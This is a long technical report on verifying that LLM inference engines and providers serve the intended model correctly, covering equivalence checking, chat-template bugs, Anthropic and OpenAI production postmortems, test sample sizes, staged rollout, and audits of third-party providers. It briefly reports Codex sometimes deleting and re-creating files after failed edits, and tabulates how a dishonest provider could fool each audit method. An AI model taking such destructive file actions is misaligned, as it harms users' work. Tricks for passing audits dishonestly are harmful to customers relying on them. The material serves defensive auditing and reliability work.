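Activation comparison tests only the prompts that someone runs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (March 2026) tries to establish that the Transformers and vLLM versions of a model compute the same function. Its system, Emerge, runs both versions once and looks for intermediate results that agree to within about 1%. For each matching pair, it proposes a general rule that would explain the agreement. For example, the results may match because both frameworks multiply by the same matrix, but one stores it with rows and columns swapped. A solver then tries to prove the rule. Emerge uses the proven rules to connect larger parts of the two programs until it reaches their outputs.

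Emerge established equivalence for models from five families, in 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and just under six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The result is only partly a proof, because the solver proved just 64 of the 86 rules required. The other 22 mostly involved attention and other merged kernels whose inner workings the solver can't analyse, and Emerge accepted these after random tests. The result also covers only the code that ran on the chosen input.

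That limit matters for bugs like Gemma 3's. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs, but one of the three it missed was a sliding-window fault in Mistral that appeared only with long prompts. TTrace, the tensor comparison tool from the fourth section, detected seven of the same 13. It was built for distributed training, so this result isn't a fair measure of activation comparison in general.

Emerge also found eight new faults, which developers confirmed. In several cases, an engine ignored a setting. GPT-2 has an option that controls the scaling of attention scores, and both Transformers and vLLM ignored it when they used certain fast attention kernels. A tester who compared only those two versions would have missed the fault, because the outputs would have matched. Emerge's developers found it because they also tried other attention kernels. The reference can therefore be wrong too, so it helps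 to run it with its simplest settings.

### What a benchmark adds

Most announcements of support for a new model rely on benchmark scores. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) reports that its version of a Google model matches the accuracy of the Transformers version. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores for two ways of dividing a model among GPUs, 94.16% and 93.86% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The two scores differ by four problems. Each has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, so this test could easily miss a fault that made one answer in a hundred wrong.

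| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation comparison | The component behind a repeatable error | Faults in formatting, or shared with the reference |
| Equivalence checking | Missing operations and ignored settings | Code that the chosen input doesn't trigger |
| Benchmark on the running server | Large errors anywhere, including formatting | Small errors, and the cause of any error |

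A benchmark is worth running because it tests the whole path from a message to an answer, including the steps before and after the model, which activation comparison and equivalence checking don't cover.

### Chat-template faults

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why the serving engine needs its own test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, many of which should lead to a tool call. The model made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

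The main cause was that the prompt lacked the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Kimi K2's chat template adds these tokens to the end of a prompt only if the engine passes an option requesting them. For security, vLLM passed only options listed by name in the template function's parameters, and this function accepted the option through a catch-all parameter instead. vLLM therefore dropped the option without reporting an error. The prompt stopped after the user's message, so the model often continued the text instead of answering.

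Two other faults caused further errors. vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template printed the lists' programming notation into the prompt. vLLM's parser also discarded otherwise valid tool calls that lacked an identifier in the required fixed format.

Comparing logits wouldn't have exposed any of these faults. Suppose the correct prompt is 500 tokens long and vLLM's version lacks the last three. If a tester copies vLLM's 497 tokens into Transformers, the logits match because both programs correctly process the same faulty prompt. If the tester instead prepares the full 500 tokens with the official tokenizer and gives them to both programs, the logits still match because this bypasses vLLM's formatting. The parser fault occurs after the logits are computed, so comparing them would miss it too.

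The developer found the missing marker in a similar way, by formatting the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to the engine. Most of the failures disappeared, which pointed to the formatting step. After the template fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's results table, or 971 according to its text. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can generate, a safeguard that vLLM lacked.

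A company can test the formatting directly by running the same conversations through the engine and the official tokenizer. The token IDs should match exactly, because this step involves no rounding. The test needs no GPU, so the company can run thousands of conversations. Two of the Kimi K2 faults involved earlier tool calls, so the conversations should include these, along with standing instructions, several turns and empty messages. To test the parser, the company can replay recorded model outputs and check that it extracts each valid tool call intact.

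Small differences in tokens can lower a model's accuracy. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that formatting the system prompt and the user's message in two separate calls gave Llama 3.1 a second start-of-text token and an empty header, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Qwen's template didn't have the problem, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

Matching the reference implementation's tokens doesn't show that the official template suits the task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a Qwen model had to score other models' behaviour for signs of misuse. With its default template, it began every reply with long reasoning, ran out of space before giving a score, and did no better than chance. The server reported no error, but counting the distinct scores would reveal the problem, since they fell from 303 to 10.

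Developers also change templates after release. Google was still correcting the template for Gemma 4 in July 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks' copy of the model's change history. The company testing the engine should record the template's hash with the weights and repeat the token test whenever the template, tokenizer or engine changes.

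## Catching faults in production

An engine can pass every test in the previous section and still give customers worse answers a week later, because operators keep changing the routing, the settings and the software around the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published three investigations of such faults. In each case, users complained before the company's own tests showed anything wrong. Outsiders can't check the companies' accounts against the server logs.

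### Two faults in Claude, August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. At the time, Claude ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

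The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and under 0.0004% on Google's.

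The token corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

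This was probably the first fault that Anthropic admitted. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that a software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and the dates match. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has become worse often prove unfounded.

### The top-k bug

Another fault affected how Claude picks tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, discards the rest, and chooses at random from those it kept. To avoid sorting the whole vocabulary, it uses a top-k operation, which finds only the k most likely tokens. This is complicated because each model is spread over tens of chips, which have to exchange their results.

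The bug developed in four steps:

1. **Mixed precision.** Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, but a TPU's vector processor works in fp32. By default, Google's XLA compiler may convert some operations to fp32 to save time. Two operations can then disagree about which token is the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds a highest probability of 0.4012 in fp32, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. Near 0.4, bf16 has steps of about 0.002 and stores 0.4012 as 0.4004, so the best token fails the test and disappears.
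2. **The workaround.** In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. They added code to work around that case.
3. **Its removal.** In August 2025, they traced the problem to the compiler's precision setting, which was working as designed. On 26 August they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
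4. **The hidden fault.** The TPU code used an approximate top-k operation, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token. The workaround had been hiding this.

The bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers turned on debugging tools or ran a different operation beforehand. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, so comparing TPU and CPU results, as in compiler fuzzing, could expose the bug, but only at a batch size that triggered it.

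Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. Engineers never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code anyway. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use.

Checking that the most likely token is always among the candidates could have exposed both the original problem and the hidden one. The check takes one comparison per generated token and doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. Except in near-ties, a missing top token is an error.

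### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, engineers' spot checks and canary releases. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new software first, to limit the harm a fault can do before the operator finds it.

None of these checks identified the problem. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an answer with a bad token could still pass a benchmark. The benchmark scores were also too noisy. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

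Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters most for catching routing errors, because a benchmark sent straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal that customers' requests are going to a different one.

Many users thought Anthropic was too slow to admit the faults. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), acknowledged two bugs on 9 September, about a month after the first complaints, and added Opus 3 three days later. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Its author suspected a link to the stricter usage limits that took effect on 28 August. The postmortem, published on 17 September, gave the percentages and dates but no change log.

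Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing public contradicts this. But the routing change of 29 August shows that an operator can accidentally make answers worse while managing its load.

### Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed a problem in their own use, and the company's main product metrics hadn't shown one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers then spent a week testing possible causes one by one.

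The team started by making faults easier to trace. A new feedback command linked each complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. All employees switched to the setup that customers used. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off, and started removing 80 more.

OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of machine to look for hardware faults. It also trained a statistical model to predict whether people kept using Codex, based on the hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and the statistical model gave this finding some support. OpenAI stopped using those machines. The evaluations are the better evidence, because the people whose requests reached the older machines may also have differed from other users.

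The engineers also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes changed language mid-sentence. In one example, an explanation of some code began in English and ended in Korean. OpenAI estimates that this affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

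Other problems came from the way Codex worked. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Accuracy falls each time this happens, and it had been happening in more sessions. After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and tried to create it again, which could do damage if the process was interrupted.

One of the most precise checks compared the tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions. It found two extra newline characters around the list of available tools. After further analysis, the team concluded that the extra characters had no effect on performance.

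Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints, which probably came from several smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex. That is plausible, but the report gives no scores or sample sizes for most of its tests, so readers cannot tell how large a fault the tests could have missed. OpenAI later created a permanent team to monitor how well Codex works in practice.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

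Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model and inference engine, not to a fault in either. Software that called the same models directly through Anthropic's API wasn't affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most left the new default in place. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

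On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to Claude Code meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Anthropic temporarily stores the processed form of a conversation so the model doesn't have to process it all again for each message. After an hour without activity, that stored copy was gone, and the model had to reprocess the conversation. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, so there would be less to reprocess. A bug made it delete old reasoning at every later turn as well.

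The model still had a record of its actions but gradually lost its reasons for them. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the stored copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use. Most of these checks did not include a session that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

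On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no drop in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Among many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

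It then promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions. Changes that might reduce quality would reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

### What users disputed

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them, because it had at first suggested that nothing was wrong. Some suspected that the company was short of computing power and was quietly rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. Willison (2026) accepts that explanation and adds that the complaints were based on real problems.

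The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude Code had gone from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away, with less reasoning. InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but one of those causes, the instruction about short answers, can't explain what she found. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) dates the files to January to March, before that instruction was introduced.

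Laurenzo also blamed updates from February, but the earliest change in the postmortem dates from March. In StanAngeloff's thread *Issue* on Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February change hid the model's reasoning from view without reducing it. Hiding the reasoning could explain some of the apparent decline, but not a real change in behaviour before March.

Other objections are unresolved. InfoQ cites a user who found the instruction about short answers still in place after Anthropic said it had removed it. Others objected that Claude Code sometimes passes tasks to the smaller model Haiku, and that users can see this happening only in detailed logs. In an automated process, a worse answer may go unnoticed for several steps.

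### Later incidents and a comparison

In May 2026, Codex users again reported worse results, this time with GPT-5.5. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex announced the next day that the team had fixed two problems from the previous 48 hours or so. OpenAI didn't explain what they were. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, by openclaweco, reports that the Chinese company's GLM-5 models gave garbled and repetitive answers in complex coding tasks. Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of coding calls a day, so a fault in even one call out of 10,000 would spoil tens of thousands a day.

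Failures that return errors are much easier to notice. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began returning errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation after six minutes and that the errors stopped within two hours. The silent faults lasted much longer. The reasons in the table are partly inferred, because the companies mostly explain in general terms why their tests missed the faults.

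| Fault | Time until the fix | Likely reason that tests missed it | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing | 30 days | They didn't run continuously in production | Continuous evaluations promised |
| Claude, wrong tokens | 8 days | Claude often recovered from single mistakes | Test for unexpected characters |
| Claude, top-k | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | Only some batch sizes triggered it | Exact top-k |
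| Codex, constrained sampling | Not given | It was rare | Complaints linked to hardware |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 34 days | They showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Old default restored |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | It required an idle session | More staff on the public version |
| Claude Code, short answers | 4 days | They covered too few kinds of task | Broader tests of instructions |

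The last fault was probably short because Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it appeared.

### How many prompts a test needs

The rarity of a fault largely determines whether a benchmark can detect it. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault makes every affected request fail. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.992 = 79.36%. An operator might compare the old and new versions on two separate groups of questions. The number needed in each group is

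n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the routing error as it was in early August,

n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1638) / 0.0064² ≈ 62,000.

In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, accuracy would have fallen to 67.2%, and about 180 questions per group would have been enough to detect the drop. The fault was 20 times as common in that hour but needed roughly 340 times fewer questions to detect, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the drop in accuracy. With a few thousand questions, the operator would probably miss the rarer fault and almost certainly detect the more common one, provided the questions took the same route as customers' requests.

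OpenAI's negative results are hard to interpret without sample sizes because, by the same formula, detecting a drop from 80% to 79% takes about 26,000 questions per group.

### Using the same prompts twice

A test comparing two versions of a model needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. When they answer different sets, most of the noise comes from some questions being harder than others. Using the same questions cancels out this noise, so the result depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

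Suppose the old version answers 3,200 of 4,000 questions correctly and the new one 3,175. If each version had answered a different set of questions, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about a quarter of the time. But suppose both answered the same questions, and 55 answers changed from right to wrong while 30 changed from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of getting 55 or more heads in 85 tosses is only about 0.5%, so the new version is probably worse.

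This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to language models. The researchers first measured how many scores flip when nothing is wrong. Running the same model again at temperature 0 flipped 1.3% of the scores. Changing the engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes made the model measurably worse.

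Detecting a drop in accuracy with 80% probability, while limiting false alarms to 5%, takes approximately 7.85 × (share of answers that flip) / (drop in accuracy)² shared questions. In the table, the share of answers that flip includes both the harmless flips that Kübler and colleagues measured and the flips caused by the fault.

| Share of requests that fail | Separate questions, per group | Same questions for both versions |
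|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 630,000 | 29,000–59,000 |
| 0.8% | 62,000 | 3,700–6,600 |
| 16% | 180 | About 70 |

The method also worked on real changes. When Kübler and colleagues switched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to an eight-bit KV cache, accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. A loss that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. An eight-bit version of the weights flipped almost as many answers (8.7% compared with 9.0%) but caused no loss of accuracy, so counting flips without checking their direction would have raised a false alarm. A four-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 18% in vLLM instead of 57%. The same file scored much higher in Transformers, which suggested a bug in vLLM.

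Pairing helps much less if the answers vary a lot between runs. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of answers to one large benchmark flipped from one run to the next. With that much noise, detecting the 0.8% fault would take about 40,000 shared questions instead of a few thousand. Paired tests should therefore run at temperature 0, but the operator also needs a separate test of the sampler at the temperatures customers use, such as checking that the sampler keeps the most likely token.

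Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. In ten runs of that benchmark, 5,604 of its 12,032 questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Removing them almost halved the test but kept 86% of the flips that four-bit weights caused.

This is good advice for finding a small general loss, such as one from quantization. To find a rare fault that ruins any answer it affects, an operator should keep the questions that the model always gets right, since any failure on one of them is suspicious. If 0.8% of requests fail, 200 such questions have an 80% chance of including at least one failure, and 373 have a 95% chance. The operator must send each question in a separate session, because with sticky routing, all the questions in one session could reach the same healthy server.

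### Testing each kind of server

A fault rarely makes every answer it affects wrong. Suppose that 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and that accuracy on those servers is 70% instead of 80%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. To detect that drop by testing the whole service with separate groups of questions, an operator would need about 3.9 million questions in each group. If the operator sends questions directly to each kind of server, 290 per group are enough, because the difference is then 10 points.

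The main reason to test every type of hardware separately is that an average across types can hide a fault that affects only one. At Anthropic, the token corruption and the top-k bug occurred only on TPUs, so averaging results over all three kinds of chip would have made them harder to detect. The tests should also vary the batch size, since the top-k bug depended on it.

An operator can detect some faults without a statistical test if the servers record the right information. For example, a short request on a server meant for long ones is a routing error regardless of the answer, and the operator can count such requests exactly. For the Claude Code bug, the operator could have counted how many reasoning blocks remained in each conversation after each turn.

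Testing more often and on more kinds of hardware increases the number of false alarms. A company that tests three kinds of chip every hour runs 72 tests a day. With a 5% limit on each test's false-alarm rate, it would get three or four false alarms a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% reduces this to about one every two weeks, but each test then needs 2.2 times as many questions.

A monitor can also add up evidence over time. *AI drift detection*, from the independent model-monitoring website AI Stupid Level, describes the Page-Hinkley test. Each day, the test adds to a running total the amount by which the score falls below its long-term average, minus a small tolerance. Suppose the average is 80, the tolerance is 0.5 and the alarm level is 5. A single day at 77 adds 2.5, which is too little to raise an alarm, and good days afterwards bring the total down. If the score stays at 78, the test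 adds 1.5 a day and raises the alarm on the fourth day.

### Staged release and rollback

Suppose the customer-service company handles 100,000 conversations a day and wants to install a new version of its inference engine. It should first run the paired test on each type of GPU, through the same public address its customers use. It can then give the new version to 1% of customers, chosen at random, and compare their conversations with those of other customers over the same hours. If the new version spoils 16% of answers, it will affect about 160 conversations on the first day instead of 16,000.

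The canary release limits the damage but doesn't make a rare fault easier to detect. If customers' problems are normally solved in 80% of conversations, one day with 1% of customers is enough to detect a drop of about 3.6 percentage points, and one day with 10% is enough to detect a drop of 1.2 points. The early routing error causes a drop of at most 0.64 points, so it would pass both stages. Finding it from these results alone would take about 31 days at 1% or three and a half days at 10%. The company should therefore rely on paired tests and exact counts for rare faults and use the canary group mainly to catch large ones, rather than stay at 1% for weeks in the hope of more certainty.

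Each stage must also last long enough to include unusual situations. Some test conversations should resume after a break of more than an hour, because the Claude Code bug never appeared after shorter breaks. The company should introduce one change at a time, including changes to routing and standing instructions. When faults overlap, as three did in August 2025, it is hard to tell which change caused which complaint.

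The old version should stay ready on some servers until the release is complete. The company should save that version's weights, engine, settings, instructions and routing rules together, since restoring only the weights wouldn't have fixed any of the faults in this section. It should also decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, so nobody has to argue about it while customers are getting bad answers.

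Engineers can roll back a release before they understand the fault. Anthropic withdrew its new sampling code from Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the bug there. After a rollback, engineers should send the failed prompts to the restored version several times. If they still fail, the new release wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

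## Checking which model an outside provider serves

The customer-service company may buy answers from an outside provider instead of running its own servers. It would have no weight file or server log to inspect, only the text it sends and receives. Many providers sell access to the same open models, and each chooses its own engine, number format and settings. A provider could therefore serve a quantized, misconfigured or entirely different model under the name the company pays for.

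Most ways of checking which model a provider serves need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, found only one that a customer can use alone, a statistical test of the model's answers. Several more tests that need only the model's text output appeared in 2026, but the most sensitive methods still need random seeds, activations or special hardware from the provider.

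### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Sampling makes even one model's answers vary, so the test checks whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set.

For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

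D = A(reference, reference) + A(provider, provider) − 2 × A(reference, provider)

where A is the average count over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model and settings, the three averages are about equal and D is near 0. Suppose the reference answers match one another at 12 of 50 positions, the provider's answers match one another at 14, and answers from different sets match at 9. D is then 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recomputes D. If only three shuffles give 8 or more, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

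With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that power stayed below 20% for 8-bit versions of smaller models, so the median doesn't reliably predict the test's power for a particular model.

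In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints (35%) failed, meaning they differed from both the fp32 and the fp16 version of Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Microsoft Azure's and Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers also varied less than the reference's, which a different sampling setting could cause, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model.

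### Models without public weights

For a closed model, the trusted reference has to be the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. It found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to specially chosen prompts with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through all three resellers. The three services were chosen because they were popular, so these figures don't describe the other 14.

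Without a trusted reference, a customer can only check whether a service has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model's top choices are nearly tied, since these are the most sensitive to small changes. The method has been run on 131 endpoints and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. It cannot detect a wrong model that the provider has served unchanged since the first day.

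### Checking the provider's calculations

A provider can make checking easier by sending a record of the model's activations with each answer. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and finished answer in a single pass, then compares the activations. This pass takes less time than generating the answer.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for honest rounding by recording only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes. For each value, the verifier compares the exponent and, where the exponents match, the fraction. It accepts a record if at most 38 exponents differ and the fractions differ only slightly. The limit of 38 lies in a wide gap between honest and altered runs:

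| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, other GPUs or attention kernels | 28 at most |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added | 67 at least |
| Different model | 125 at least |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but subtler changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and bf16, and they didn't test compressed KV caches.

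*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers two more sensitive methods. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier each combine their activations into a few weighted sums, using the same random weights, and the verifier measures how far apart the sums are. Token-DiFR needs only the answer and the random seed used for sampling. Many engines sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier adds the same random numbers, so it should nearly always choose the same token if the provider runs the claimed model.

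Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "credit", 5.2 for "refund" and 2.1 for "voucher". If the provider returned "refund", the gap of 0.1 could be rounding, but if it returned "voucher", the gap of 3.2 is suspicious. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, but small faults also leave most tokens unchanged. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on other GPUs.

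The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 after 300 tokens | 0.9997 after 2 tokens |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.998 after 3,000 tokens | 0.998 after 8 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.769 after 10,000 tokens | Doesn't check sampling |

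These figures depend on which differences count as legitimate. For this model, the Transformers library differed from vLLM by more than an FP8 cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left Transformers out of their main results. An auditor who used their limits could wrongly accuse a provider that runs Transformers.

Cryptographic proofs would avoid the problem of tolerances, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove answers from unmodified production engines, but this again requires a tolerance for rounding.

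### Attestation by the hardware

Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs support it. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware, operating system and serving software.

The customer sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs this number and the measurements with a private key that only the chip should hold. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurements against hashes of software that somebody has inspected. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old signed statement. The signed statement should also include the key for the encrypted connection. Otherwise the provider could present one machine's signed statement and answer requests from another.

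If the measurements cover only the software, that software must hash the model's files and load only those on an approved list, such as the signed list in the third section. Attestation then shows which engine and weights are running, but not that they work correctly. A version of vLLM with the Gemma 3 attention bug would still produce a valid attestation.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. This slowdown is small enough to make attestation practical, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and trust that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel processors by tapping the connection to the memory, and a dishonest provider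 has the physical access needed to do the same.

A measurement is useful only if outsiders can find out which software it represents. For Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, Apple adds the measurements of every production release to a public log. The user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there. When Apple announced the system in 2024, it promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple publishes the source code of only some components, so outsiders must examine the rest in compiled form. Apple also designs the chips and operates the servers, so users depend on one company for the whole chain.

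### How a provider could pass dishonestly

Every method has a known weakness that a dishonest provider could exploit:

| Test | How a provider could pass it |
|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Tell the model what to answer |
| Published benchmarks | Recognize the questions and send them to the real model |
| Model equality testing | Replace only some of the answers |
| Average probability of the answers' tokens | Adjust the temperature until the average matches |
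| Comparison at temperature 0 | Use the real model only at temperature 0 |
| Activation records | Write the answer with a cheap model, then run the real one over it once |
| Attestation | Extract the chip's signing key |

A provider that uses a different model for only some answers is hard to catch, because most of the answers still come from the original. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from an 8-bit version of a model and the rest from the original, model equality testing detected the substitution no better than chance.

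Several of these tricks work only if the provider can recognize an audit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) therefore draws new everyday questions for each test instead of a fixed list. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) makes the provider commit to a record of the model's internal values before the verifier's query arrives, so the provider can't serve customers one model and the verifier another. A company can get some of the same protection by auditing answers to its customers' real questions.

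### Vendor verifiers and provider rankings

Model developers want providers to run their models correctly, since users blame the model when a provider makes a mistake. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot AI's first verifier for Kimi K2, which sent a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compared the provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

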